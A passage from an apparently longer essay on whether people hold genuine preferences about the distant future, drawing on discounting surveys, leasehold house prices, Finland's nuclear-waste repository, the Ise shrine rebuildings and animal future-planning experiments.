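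Someone committed to the view that practice uncovers preferences could say that Ruth has a preference about 3026 even if she fails all these tests, because only a thousand years of feedback would bring it out. Nothing she said or did could then count against this claim, but the claim also couldn't help anyone find out what she prefers.

The council may not need exact figures if most residents' ranges lie entirely above 30 dollars. To check, it could write two honest ballots, one worded as favourably as possible to the cheap store and the other to the durable store, and see whether most residents vote for the durable store on both.

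## Whether answers about the far future hold steady

Researchers have asked thousands of people to weigh the interests of future generations against their own, often by having them choose between saving some lives now and saving more lives in the future. If these people had definite preferences and could report them accurately, different ways of asking should have produced roughly the same answer.

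### Forty-five lives for one

In late 1990, interviewers telephoned Maryland households and described two government programmes to control pollution. The programmes cost the same, and there was only enough money for one. Programme A would save 100 lives now. Programme B would save 200 lives, and half the households were told this would happen in 25 years, the rest in 100 years. The interviewers then changed the number of lives in Programme B, raising it for people who had chosen A and lowering it for people who had chosen B.

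Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, analysed this poll together with two others. They estimated that the median respondent valued one life saved today the same as about six lives saved 25 years from now, or about 45 saved 100 years from now. The 100-year figure comes from 442 people.

If 45 lives a century from now are worth one today, the discount rate is about 3.9 per cent a year. If that rate stays constant for ten centuries, one life today would be worth 45^10, or about 3.4 × 10^16, lives in the year 3026. That is more than four million times the present population of the world. It is hard to believe that anybody would let so many people die in 3026 to save one stranger now.

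Cropper and colleagues didn't ask about the year 3026, and their data count against a constant discount rate. The median respondent's rate was 17 per cent a year over five years, 7 per cent over 25 years and under 4 per cent over a century. They therefore tried a formula in which the rate is inversely proportional to the delay, so that the number of lives in t years that equal one life today is about t^0.8. This gives 39 lives after a hundred years, which is close to the survey result, but only about 245 after a thousand. Someone could quite easily hold that preference. They also tried a formula in which the rate falls in a straight line, reaching zero after 122 years and then turning negative. They point out that this formula can only be an approximation over a limited range.

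The respondents' answers about the next hundred years are therefore compatible with valuing one life today at either 245 or 34 quadrillion lives in 3026. We would expect this on the practice view, according to which people's short-term habits can be extended in many incompatible ways.

Even at a hundred years, answers varied widely around the median. Given the choice between saving 100 lives now and 7,000 in a century, 47 per cent chose the 100. Some of them might have done so however many lives the later programme saved, in which case they weren't trading present lives against future ones. About one respondent in ten preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people.

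Interviewers in a Washington poll also asked the people who always chose to save lives now why they had done so. About 32 per cent said that one should live day by day, 31 per cent said that technology would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said that the future was uncertain. The figure of 45 lives combines such beliefs with pure time preference, and we can't tell how much each contributes.

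A comparison with money gives the practice view more support. In their national survey, Cropper and colleagues also asked people to choose between an imaginary lottery prize of 10,000 dollars now and a larger one in five or ten years. Over five years, the median respondent discounted money at 20 per cent a year and lives at 17 per cent, and people who always took the money now discounted lives more heavily than others. Perhaps they had learned to discount later benefits from handling money, and applied the same habit to strangers' lives. But a general distrust of promises about the future would produce the same pattern.

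### Other questions, other answers

Frederick (2003), in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, gave 401 people several versions of these questions, and the results varied widely. In many versions, people showed no preference for current generations over future ones. He suggests that different versions evoke or suppress different considerations, such as uncertainty.

One version offered a choice between saving 300 lives in the respondent's own generation and saving 100 lives in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the even split. The median respondent in the earlier polls would have counted the 100 lives in the children's generation as about 17 lives today and the 100 in the grandchildren's as about 9, assuming a generation lasts 25 years. The even split would then have been worth about 126 lives, compared with 300 for the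 other programme.

However, the 80 per cent may not have valued all three generations equally. Both programmes save 300 people, so someone who cared only about how many lives were saved, not when, would have had no preference between them. People may have chosen the even split because equal shares look fair. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, had the same worry about their survey of nearly 10,000 British adults and changed the question partway through to check.

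Their interviewers handed people a card with three health policies. Policy A would save 3 million lives in the respondent's generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. Policy B would save nobody in the respondent's generation and 3 million in each of the others. Policy C would save 2 million in each. Only 13 per cent chose A, while 54 per cent chose C. The researchers then changed Policy C to save 1 million, 2 million and 3 million, so that it clearly favoured later generations. Support for A rose to 23 per cent, but 51 per cent still chose C. When they asked about preventing floods instead of saving lives, 40 per cent chose C in both versions, and about 30 per cent chose A.

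Graham and colleagues conclude that many people value concern for future generations. Each life-saving policy saves 6 million people, so anyone who adds up lives and gives later ones even slightly less weight should choose A, and most people didn't. Oddly, though, support for Policy C hardly changed when its contents did. In both versions, C gave the respondent's own generation more than B and less than A, so some people may have picked it as a reasonable compromise without weighing the generations at all. The card also mentioned "your grandchildren's generation", which makes later people sound like family, unlike the strangers who will live in the valley in 3026.

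The effect of having children also differs from survey to survey, so a single survey could easily mislead a researcher about parents in general. Cropper and colleagues found that people with children at home discounted lives more heavily over 25 years or longer, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while the children were young. Graham and colleagues, however, found that people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely than parents to choose the life-saving policy that favoured their own generation.

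Steinke and Trautmann (2021), in *Preferences for the Far Future*, studied a question closer to the problem of the waste store. They asked 1,201 people online how much they cared about the state of the environment in the next few years, after their own lifetime, and a few centuries from now, when all their friends, family and descendants would be dead. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answers were 4.5, 4.4 and 4.2.

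They then asked people what share of their income they would give up to keep the environment stable. Some read that it would stay stable only for the next few decades, and others for the next few centuries, with many of the benefits coming after their deaths. Both groups would give up about 10 per cent on average if everyone else had committed to paying the same share, and about 8 per cent if they didn't know what others would pay. Steinke and Trautmann conclude that people care about the far future for its own sake, but that doubts about other people's contributions reduce what they will pay.

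The equal payments could also mean that people place little value on the later centuries. An environment that stays stable for centuries is also stable for the next few decades, so the people asked about centuries were offered the same near-term stability and much more, yet they were willing to pay no more for it. The payments were hypothetical, and everyone was first asked about giving up 10 per cent of their income before moving on to higher or lower shares. A first number can strongly affect later answers, so the average of almost exactly 10 per cent may reflect that starting point as much as the value people place on the environment.

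### How many generations should count

Researchers can also ask people directly how far ahead we should look. A traditional principle of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, is that people should consider how their decisions will affect the seventh generation to come. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked Americans how many future generations we should consider in collective decisions, counting 25 years as a generation (*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, 2025).

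Respondents were sorted into two groups by their answers to a separate questionnaire. About a fifth expressed high concern for future people however distant they were, and the rest expressed less concern for more distant people. On average, the high-concern group said we should consider about nineteen generations, and the rest said about nine, or 225 years. When a new sample answered the same question about government legislation, the averages were fourteen for the high-concern group and eight for the rest.

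The question opened with the statement that the obligation to protect the world for future generations is "a universal value that most people share", which made it awkward to answer "none". The answers also varied widely. In the larger group the standard deviation was 17, nearly twice the average, so a minority must have pulled the average up by naming very large numbers.

The larger group's average answer implies that we need not consider the year 3026, which is forty generations away. Other measures in the same paper give different limits. When Law and colleagues asked people how much obligation they felt to each block of five generations, or had them divide 100 points of moral concern between present and future generations, the answers fell to nearly zero only after about fifty generations, or 1,250 years. When people rated their concern for each generation separately, from 0 to 3, the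 larger group's average dropped below 1 at the eighth generation.

Law and colleagues note that this last result matches the seventh-generation principle. But an average below 1 doesn't show how far ahead each person's concern extends. If half of a group gives the eighth generation 2 points and the other half gives it none, the average is 1, although nobody gave it 1 point.

### Answers that move when people think

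Law and colleagues also tested whether they could extend people's concern. They asked some participants to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail and picking up the pieces before anyone got hurt. These participants then read arguments that future people matter whenever they live, that our decisions affect them, and that we have a responsibility to improve their lives. Finally, they wrote down their thoughts. Concern extended about 1,000 years ahead among people who did the exercise, compared with about 250 years among those who didn't. Most of the underlying scores shifted modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation.

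Supporters of the direct-concern view could say that the participants already accepted a general rule against hurting people, and that the exercise helped them notice that it also covers people in the far future. However, the participants read arguments for only one side before saying how much they agreed. Reading about the special claims of neighbours and family might have moved them the other way. The exercise also raised their concern for people alive today, so part of the effect may be that they rated everyone more generously. Law and colleagues leave open how long the effect lasts.

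Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found a similar shift in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly all of us would rank them in that order, but we can also ask whether the difference between the first and second is greater than the difference between the second and third. Derek Parfit had argued, about a similar case, that the difference between near-extinction and extinction is much greater, because extinction also prevents everything humanity might have gone on to achieve.

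In their main British experiment, just under a quarter of people agreed with Parfit. The researchers first told another group that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but that extinction would leave no future. About half of this group agreed with him. When the researchers described the future that humanity would lose as very good, about three quarters agreed.

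The last of these increases needn't involve any change of mind. Losing a wonderful future is worse than losing a mediocre one, so people with a settled preference could give different answers about the two. The effect of the reminder is more puzzling, because people already knew that no one comes after the last human being.

People's answers after being reminded of the lost future don't necessarily show what they really thought, because the reminder also affected what they concentrated on. They may have been concentrating on billions of deaths and overlooked the lost future. But reminding them of the survivors' grief instead might have moved some of them back. The test is whether people would settle on the same answer whichever point they heard last.

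### What the answers express

In construal level theory, the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that the further away something is, the more abstractly people think about it. It can be distant in time or space, socially distant, or unlikely. For example, a woman who has agreed to speak at a conference next year thinks about sharing her ideas, but the week before, she thinks about train times and slides. People thinking abstractly give more weight to whether something is desirable and less to whether it is practical.

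On this theory, a resident who considers the year 3026 tends to think about protecting the innocent, while next year's bill makes her think about 30 dollars. Both thoughts may be sincere. But her support for the store could weaken as the first payment approaches, just as the speaker's enthusiasm does, even though the people the store protects are no nearer than before. The theory alone doesn't predict how much people will care about the far future.

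In *Collective Futures* (2013), Paul Bain and colleagues studied what people care about when they picture a future society. Across eight studies, 595 people imagined society in 2050, which was only 37 years away, after a change such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, technology, values and the character of its people. Only their expectations of how warm and moral people would be consistently predicted whether they supported the change now. Support could also shape those expectations, since people who already favour a change may imagine that it will make everyone nicer.

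Robin Hanson has argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that abstract thinking about distant matters largely serves to make a good impression. We think practically about next week's food or rent because mistakes there hurt us, but mistakes about distant centuries barely affect us, so we are free to hold ideals that make us attractive as friends and allies. In his view, a person who hopes that future people will be kind and honest is mainly showing which qualities she admires now. Similarly, residents who say they care about the year 3026 may believe it, but they would hold that belief because it impresses their neighbours.

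The same lack of personal stakes can support the opposite reading. We don't let people judge disputes in which they have money at stake, because we expect them to be fairer when they have nothing to gain. Someone thinking about the year 3026 has no money at stake and no relatives to favour, so her answer may show unusually clearly what she values. It is also reasonable to care most about whether future people will be kind and honest, because people with kind and honest neighbours generally have better lives.

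Some of the survey evidence fits Hanson's account. When Steinke and Trautmann's respondents didn't know what others would pay, they offered 8.3 per cent of their income on average, but they thought other people would give up only 4.7 per cent. Fifty-eight per cent offered more than they expected from others. Either they underestimated other people or they exaggerated their own generosity. Steinke and Trautmann favour the first explanation, and people who have watched governments fail to protect the environment have some reason for pessimism. But we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because nobody actually had to pay.

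Other evidence is harder for Hanson to explain. Nearly half of the Maryland respondents who were asked about a century ahead told a stranger on the telephone that they would save 100 people now rather than 7,000 a century later. If people used questions about the distant future mainly to show off their ideals, we might have expected more of them to choose the 7,000. Hanson could reply that helping people in danger today makes a good impression too. But if either answer could be an attempt to impress, these surveys don't test his account, and we would have to look at what people do when nobody is watching or when they have to give something up. Even then, wanting credit for a concern doesn't prove that the concern is fake.

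### Disagreement and changes of mind

Residents can disagree sharply about the year 3026 even if each has held the same view for decades. If one always says that two generations matter and another always says fifty, their average describes neither view, but both preferences are stable. The wide spread of answers in the American surveys is therefore not evidence that people's preferences are unstable. Broad agreement does not prove stability either, since a whole town may change its mind together.

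Experiments that give different wordings to different people can help show how unstable their answers are. Schubert and his colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so without the reminder about half as many of the second group would have agreed with Parfit. The reminder must therefore have changed the answers of at least a quarter of that group. The true proportion could be higher, because the reminder may have moved some people towards Parfit's view and others away from it. We can't make the same calculation from the Maryland poll and the British survey, because they covered different populations and policies, decades apart.

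Researchers have to ask the same person again to find out whether her answer is stable. Suppose 60 of 100 residents vote for the durable store in a trial ballot in March, and 60 do so again in June. They may be the same 60 people. But if every resident had picked at random each time, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing the durable store, we would expect the same totals, and about 48 of the 100 would have changed their vote. The council could distinguish these cases only by matching each person's two ballots.

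The psychologist Kris Kirby reported in 2009 that people who discounted delayed payments steeply tended to do so again when he tested them about a year later. The payments were delayed by weeks or months, well within the range that people have practised. The surveys about future generations did not retest people in this way. Cropper and colleagues asked follow-up questions, but in the same telephone call and with different numbers. The British survey drew a new sample for each round, and neither Steinke and Trautmann nor Law and colleagues repeated their questions with the same respondents.

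Giving people the same survey twice isn't enough to show that their preferences are stable, because they might remember their earlier answers or always tick the middle box. A more informative survey would ask respondents in March how many lives in 3026 are worth one today, then in June offer them choices between two programmes, using numbers above and below their earlier answer. A respondent who had said 245 should choose to save one person now over 100 in 3026, but 1,000 people in 3026 over one now.

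## Whether anyone acts on a thousand-year horizon

People sacrifice nothing by answering a survey about future generations, so what they give up when they donate to charity, buy property or construct buildings with effects that reach centuries ahead is a better test of how much the far future motivates them.

### Ten dollars for a stranger

In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno let 2,448 Americans divide $20 between themselves and a real charity that works to reduce air pollution. Some read that their gift would help people with asthma and similar illnesses today. Others read that it would help people with those illnesses 200 years from now. The first group gave $10.50 on average, and the second gave $9.89.

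Afterwards, everyone imagined a person with such an illness, either today or in 200 years, and rated their own distress and concern on a scale from 1 to 9. The ratings averaged 6.03 for the present sufferer and 5.33 for the future one. Coleman and DeSteno calculate that this difference in empathy explains the whole difference in gifts. But people rated their empathy after deciding what to give, so those who had given little may have reported less concern to match their gifts.

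People seemed to expect later suffering to hurt about as much. In an earlier experiment, participants read about a woman named Mary who breaks her ankle, either now or in 25 years. They felt less distress about the later accident but predicted about the same amount of pain. In the last experiment, spending 30 seconds picturing Mary's face and the sounds she made raised empathy for someone 200 years away to the level felt for someone alive now. That experiment didn't include a request for money, so we don't know whether donations would have risen too.

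The gifts appear to strongly support the direct-concern view. If they measured concern exactly, concern would fall by only 6 per cent over a delay of 200 years, a discount rate of about 0.03 per cent a year. The Maryland respondents, by contrast, counted 45 lives a century from now as equal to one today.

However, each participant saw only one version of the appeal, so nobody had to choose between helping people now and helping people later. When Coleman and DeSteno asked another group to choose between treating 3 people now and 300 people in 50 years, the answers leaned towards the 3. Participants may also have split the money roughly in half because they do that for any decent cause. Promising ten dollars also cost each person about 2 cents on average, because the researchers carried out the decisions of only five participants, chosen at random.

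### What people do unprompted

Coleman and DeSteno asked people to give money to a cause, but on most days nobody asks them to. In *Who Cares About The Future?*, a post on his blog, Robin Hanson reports polls that asked people how much weight they put, across all their choices, on things that will happen after they die. The median of 531 answers was 3.3 per cent. When he asked separately about effects on different groups, the median was 9.4 per cent for people's children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews, and 1.2 per cent for everyone else. Each of these two questions drew a little over 200 answers.

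The medians contradict one another. What happens to a woman's grandchildren after her death is only part of what happens then, so she can't consistently give it more weight than the whole. Different people may have answered each question, but Hanson thinks the wording matters, because a question that mentions children makes people think of them. He trusts the answer about the wider category more, and concludes that people care very little about anything after their death apart from their family. If we take 3.3 per cent as the total and divide it in the proportions people gave for the parts, less than 0.4 per cent is left for everyone outside the family.

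A reader of the post objected that the polls describe Hanson's followers, not the general population. The respondents were also guessing at their own motives, which people often misjudge.

Even a small share could pay for the waste store. For a household earning 50,000 dollars a year, 0.4 per cent is 200 dollars, and the durable store costs 30. But that share has to cover everything the household wants for anybody outside the family after its members die, and most of it may be meant for the first few years. Hanson didn't ask how far into the future people's concern extended.

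Hanson asked what people most try to promote through their actions. Their deep values and intellectual opinions ranked near the top, above family. He sees no plausible way for people's usual methods of promoting these to have much effect in the long run, so he infers that people are mostly promoting what they care about now.

### The price of a flat after 2126

Home buyers have far more at stake than people answering polls. In England, Wales and Singapore, a buyer can get a freehold, which lasts forever, or a leasehold, which lasts for a fixed term. Leases commonly start at 99 to 999 years, and the buyer pays nearly everything upfront. When the lease ends, the home goes back to the freeholder. The difference in price between a freehold and an otherwise identical leasehold is therefore what buyers pay for the years after the lease ends.

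In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015) used the price difference between leasehold and freehold homes to estimate how heavily buyers discount the distant future. They found that homes with 100-year leases sold for 10 to 15 per cent less than freeholds, and homes with leases of 125 to 150 years for 5 to 8 per cent less. Homes with more than 700 years left on the lease sold for the same price as freeholds.

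The price gap between freehold and leasehold flats implies a discount rate. If a freehold flat costs 300,000 pounds and an identical flat with a 100-year lease costs 255,000, the extra 45,000 pounds buys the flat from 2126 onwards. If the flat's value rises with rents, at about 0.7 per cent a year after inflation, it will be worth roughly 600,000 pounds by then. For 45,000 pounds to grow to 600,000 in a hundred years, it must earn about 2.6 per cent a year, which is the buyer's discount rate.

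More generally, if r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of rents and T is the number of years left on the lease, the gap as a share of the freehold price is

e^(−(r − g)T)

If r − g, the discount rate minus rent growth, is 1.9 per cent, the price gap between a freehold and a leasehold is 15 per cent for a 100-year lease and 6 per cent for a 150-year one, close to the gaps in actual prices. But housing has returned at least 6.5 per cent a year. A buyer who discounted every year at that rate would pay only 0.3 per cent more for the freehold, or about 900 pounds. Giglio and colleagues conclude that buyers discount distant rents at a much lower rate than near ones.

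They also checked other explanations for the gap. Leasehold and freehold homes with the same observable features rented for the same amount, so freeholds probably weren't simply nicer. Owners of both kinds had similar incomes, and differences in how quickly homes sold didn't explain the gap either.

At a net rate of 1.9 per cent, everything that happens after a 999-year lease ends is worth less than a penny on a 300,000-pound flat. Buyers who value the distant future at that rate would pay the same price as buyers who don't care about it at all, so the missing price gap for the longest leases doesn't prove that nobody cares about the year 3026. We can learn something from these sales about the next century or two, but almost nothing about a thousand years.

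Even a buyer who pays more for a freehold than for a 100-year lease may be thinking only about resale. Suppose she plans to sell in ten years and doesn't care what happens to the flat after that. She expects the freehold to be worth about 322,000 pounds by then and the lease, with 90 years left, about 263,000. At a discount rate of 2.6 per cent, the difference of roughly 58,000 pounds is worth 45,000 to her today, which is exactly the extra she would pay if she cared about the flat after 2126. The next buyer can reason the same way with 80 years left, and so on, so ten buyers who each look ten years ahead can produce the same price as one buyer who looks a hundred years ahead.

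Giglio and colleagues can accept this. They note that people trade leases in active resale markets, and they warn against treating the discounting parameters in one of their models as "deep primitives". Each buyer can rely on the expected resale price, just as the learning rule in the juice example uses the estimate for the next state in place of everything that follows. Resale prices can't account for the health of people in 3026 in the same way, because residents can't sell their health to the next owner. A safe store might raise house prices next spring, but only if buyers cared about the safety or expected later buyers to care.

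### A store for 100,000 years

Resale doesn't explain well why anyone would build a nuclear-waste repository. In October 2026, Finland licensed the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The licence allows the company Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of fuel at Olkiluoto. Posiva hasn't set a starting date, and the nuclear regulator must inspect the facility before burial begins. According to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026), burial should continue into the 2120s, after which Posiva will fill in and close the repository and the state will take responsibility for the fuel.

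Finland's repository will hold used nuclear fuel about 430 metres down in bedrock, in iron and copper canisters surrounded by clay. It is meant to keep the fuel safely contained for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*.

Finns could have supported the repository for more immediate reasons. The power companies need somewhere to put their fuel, and people living near the reactors may want it out of sight. These motives help explain why Finland built a repository, but not why it built one to last 100,000 years. One that stayed safe for 300 years would have protected everyone now alive, along with their children and grandchildren. The designers may have applied an ordinary rule against exposing people to dangerous radiation, which meant planning far beyond 3026 because the fuel stays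 dangerous for so long. That would be a good example of the general principles behind the direct-concern view.

It may also be that no official wanted to be the one to propose a store with a limited lifespan. We can't tell how much Finland gave up for the people of 3026 without knowing how much cheaper a 300-year store would have been. If most of the money went on digging the tunnels, making the store last for later millennia may have added little to the cost.

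The people who run the repository will learn in short cycles. Posiva must give the regulator a new safety assessment within ten years. The regulator's project manager called the start of operation the "first experience" of how the plans work in practice, and said people must learn from it. The operators can find out quite soon whether the machinery places a canister properly, but not whether the copper will last 100,000 years.

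The town has to keep paying for its durable store, but once Posiva closes its repository, the fuel should stay contained even if later Finns stop caring about it. To act on a very long horizon, a society therefore needs to keep its preference only until the work is finished. Finland has already spent more than 40 years preparing and expects to need another hundred.

### Sixty-three shrines

People at Ise in Japan have maintained a shrine for thirteen centuries by rebuilding it about every twenty years, a tradition first documented in 690. The Associated Press (2025) describes the 63rd rebuilding, which costs 390 million dollars, takes about nine years and ends in 2033. Builders will replace 125 buildings with identical ones, using techniques that each generation teaches the next. According to *Ise Jingu (long version)*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), they put each new shrine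 beside the old one so that carpenters can look at the old building while they work on the new one.

During the ceremonies, the workers shout, "A building for 1,000 years! 10,000 years!" They know this building will stand for only a couple of decades, so they presumably mean the shrine, which people keep rebuilding. If they mean it literally, they have a preference about the year 3026. But each of them also has reasons that would be enough for a single rebuilding. A carpenter may want to honour the deity, do fine work and teach an apprentice. If every generation had reasons like these, the shrine would still be there in 3026 even if nobody had ever had a preference about that year.

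The cypress groves are slightly better evidence of long-range concern, because the trees often take longer than a human life to grow. Someone who plants a cypress for a roof she will never see isn't doing it to enjoy the roof, but she might be doing it because it is her job and her predecessor did the same. Suppose she learned that the rebuilding would end before her trees were ready. If she kept planting, she was following a routine, whereas stopping would mean the later shrine was part of her reason. Even then, it would show only that she looked as far ahead as the trees would take to grow.

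None of the carpenters has worked on more than a few rebuildings, but the community that maintains the shrine has completed 62. In this sense, a group can have practice that none of its members has, because it can keep what it learns after they die. For example, if one generation finds that a joint rots within fifteen years, it can teach the next to cut the joint differently, and nobody needs to have seen every version.

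That practice consists of many twenty-year cycles, however, and repeating a short cycle doesn't turn it into a long one. Perhaps the community has also completed one long cycle, since rulers set up the custom in the seventh century and people today can see how it turned out and decide whether to change it. To judge whether it succeeded, though, they need to know what it was for. Visit Mie's *Evolving to Stay the Same* mentions several theories, such as preserving the shrine's dignity or marking a new era, but adds that no one knows for certain. People today can therefore be glad that the shrine has lasted without knowing whether its founders would be.

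The dates also suggest that the custom has been less regular than it sounds. Sixty-two intervals of exactly twenty years, starting in 690, would have brought the 63rd rebuilding to 1930, about a century before it will finish. Some intervals must have been longer, perhaps much longer, and people resumed the work each time. Other communities no doubt abandoned their customs for good, and we notice Ise partly because its custom survived. Ise shows that short practices can add up to thirteen centuries, but we can't judge from it how often this happens.

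### A hundred years at a time

If short practices can add up in this way, perhaps no one needs to plan for a thousand years. People could plan for the next hundred and aim to leave the world in good enough condition for their successors to do the same. The people of 2126 will know more than we do about their own future, so we lose little by leaving later decisions to them. We also usually influence the far future only through a long chain of other people's actions. Builders laid the first stone of Cologne Cathedral in 1248, but that stone would have achieved almost nothing without the later workers, who finished the cathedral in 1880 after a pause of centuries.

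This is a good argument about most decisions. Ruth doesn't need to choose a language or a form of government for the valley in 3026, and would probably choose badly. But the argument holds only if people can still prevent a harm once it comes within their horizon. If they must act more than a hundred years before it happens, people who plan a hundred years at a time will start too late.

The cheap waste store could be a case of this kind. Suppose it will leak in 3026, and engineers can make it safe only before the town seals it for good in 2076. If the council of 2026 and every council after it plan 100 years ahead, none will consider the leak until 2926, which is 850 years after the last chance to prevent it.

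Supporters of hundred-year plans can reply that good planners also consider the condition in which a plan leaves the world. A half-grown cypress is worth something at the end of the plan even though nobody can use it yet, just as a lease is worth something to a buyer who means to sell in ten years. But the buyer can estimate the lease's resale price from the market. To decide what a sealed store is worth in 2126, the council has to ask what will happen to it afterwards and care about the answer, which means looking much further than a hundred years ahead.

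The council might try to avoid this with a rule to leave the people of 2126 at least as able to get what they want as people are today. If the people of 2126 also care only about the next hundred years, a leak in 3026 takes away nothing they want. The first council can therefore choose the cheap store without breaking the rule. Someone has to care about people more than a hundred years ahead to see the leak as a loss.

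A short horizon can also make people spend too little on a danger they do see. Suppose an asteroid has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people. Someone who counts only people alive today would put the average loss at 8,000 lives. Someone who also counts the next 33 generations, assuming each is as large as ours, would put it at 272,000. Both would want to stop the asteroid, but the second would have reason to spend far more on doing so.

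Such cases may be uncommon, and they aren't always obvious in advance. If engineers in 2926 could drill into the old store and remove the waste, the town would have been right to leave the problem to them. Otherwise, the residents who voted in 2026 were among the last people whose preferences about 3026 could have made a difference.

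## What animals' preferences about future states show

A squirrel that buries nuts in October will have food in January, but most of us would hesitate to say that it prefers a January with food to one without, since it may not know that January is coming. The carpenters at Ise could similarly keep their shrine standing until 3026 without having any preference about that year. People in general may be like the squirrel in this respect. What they do now will make the year 3026 better or worse, but they may have no preference about how it goes.

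Unlike squirrels, people talk about the year 3026. Defenders of the practice view can reply that such talk may be a routine, like the squirrel's digging. To judge the analogy, we need to know what the squirrel lacks and whether people have it.

### Why a squirrel buries nuts

Natural selection can produce behaviour that prepares an animal for the future, even if the animal expects nothing. Some blackcaps, a kind of warbler, migrate from Germany towards Africa, and others migrate to Britain. When researchers bred birds from both groups in captivity, the young headed in the same direction as their parents, wherever they had grown up. Similarly, a young squirrel buries its first nuts before it has lived through a winter, so it can't be acting on a memory of going hungry in one.

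An animal can also learn from results. According to Mongabay's *Birds plan for the future* (2007), squirrels store food out of habit, whereas western scrub-jays learn from earlier shortages. Nicola Clayton and her colleagues let scrub-jays hide peanuts and wax worms, their favourite food, and then let them return to their hiding places either four hours or four days later. For some birds, the researchers had replaced the worms with foul-tasting ones. After two rounds these jays were hiding fewer worms than peanuts, and by the fourth they had almost stopped hiding worms, although they still chose fresh worms to eat at once.

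A jay that stops hiding worms need not expect anything about the next batch. If it remembers burying the worms when it digs them up, their nasty taste could put it off burying more, just as a burn puts a child off touching the stove.

An animal's behaviour is guided by a represented future only if it depends on what the animal currently expects it to lead to. Anthony Dickinson and a colleague tested for this in 1981. Rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave each rat an aversion to one of the two foods. When they returned the lever, it delivered nothing, so the rats couldn't learn anything new by pressing it. Rats with an aversion to the food the lever used to deliver pressed least, so they must have connected pressing with that particular food. A pure habit would have continued despite the aversion,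 as in William James's story of a man who went upstairs to change for dinner and got into bed instead.

So it is reasonable to say the rats preferred one outcome to another, although the outcome was only moments away. We hesitate to say the same of the squirrel because we have no similar evidence that its digging depends on any expectation about January.

### What a thirsty rat has to learn

A rat can expect an outcome without knowing its value. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied how rats learn the value of an outcome in a particular state of need, a process psychologists call incentive learning.

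*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Only the sugar water relieves thirst, but the rats didn't work any harder for it unless they had already drunk it while thirsty. Similarly, rats that have learned to press a lever for food when hungry don't press less when full until they have eaten that food on a full stomach. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports this effect, called incentive learning, in mice as well.

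Of the experimental results, this one comes closest to supporting the first premise of the practice argument, that preferences which guide conduct form through acting, experiencing the result and adjusting. The thirsty rats knew which action brought sugar water and had drunk it many times, but they didn't act on their need for it until they had drunk it while thirsty. If people are like this, a resident could know exactly what each store will do to the valley in 3026 and still have nothing to make her prefer one of them.

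However, the rats needed less than the premise requires. They only had to taste the sugar water while thirsty to combine its value with what they already knew about the chain, without having to pull the chain in that state and adjust to what came out. The experiment shows that they needed experience of the outcome, which is only one part of a cycle of practice. Residents already know what it is like to drink clean water and to be ill, so they don't need to wait until 3026 for that experience.

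People can also want or avoid things they have never experienced, in cases where the rats could not. A traveller who has never had malaria will pack the tablets because a doctor has told her what the disease does, and she can infer from past fevers and headaches that she wants to avoid it. Not all of a rat's responses depend on this kind of learning from experience, either. Its automatic reactions to a signal that food is coming change as soon as its needs change.

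Defenders of the practice view can point out that the traveller is protecting her own body next month, and has a lifetime's experience of being ill and trusting doctors. That makes malaria a much easier case than the valley in 3026. But the malaria case shows that a person can value an outcome based on a description, which no experimenter could give the rats.

### Acting for a need one does not yet feel

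The rats were working for things they needed at the time. In 1997 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis proposed that animals other than humans can act only on current needs. They called this the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, after the researchers whose ideas they had combined. If it is true, an animal that has just eaten can't store food in anticipation of being hungry tomorrow. People do this when they buy breakfast on the way home from a large dinner.

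Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, explain that researchers came to treat the hypothesis as the crucial test because an animal that can imagine living through a future scene should be able to act now on the needs it would feel there. According to *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, the main difficulty is making sure that the animal doesn't already want the reward. The same review describes the "spoon test", named after an Estonian tale in which a girl dreams of a pudding she can't eat because she has no spoon, so the next night she puts one under her pillow. To pass, an animal has to collect a tool in one place and save it for use in another, with nothing in front of it to prompt the choice.

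In a 2007 experiment by Caroline Raby, Clayton and colleagues, scrub-jays spent some mornings over six days in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they had to wait two hours for food. The food was powdered so that the birds couldn't hide it. On the last evening, without warning, the experimenters gave them whole items of food and access to both rooms. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on how people and animals deal with time, the eight jays hid about 16 items on average in the room without breakfast and about 5 in the other, although they weren't hungry. In a second experiment, which *Episodic memory in animals?* describes, one room offered peanuts in the morning and the other offered dog kibble. The jays tended to hide kibble in the peanut room and peanuts in the kibble room.

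Before that evening the birds had never hidden food in either room during the experiment, so they can't have been repeating a habit that had been rewarded there. But they may have been following a simpler rule of hiding each food wherever they hadn't been finding it. Spreading food out like this would protect it from thieves, and a jay could do it without thinking about the next morning.

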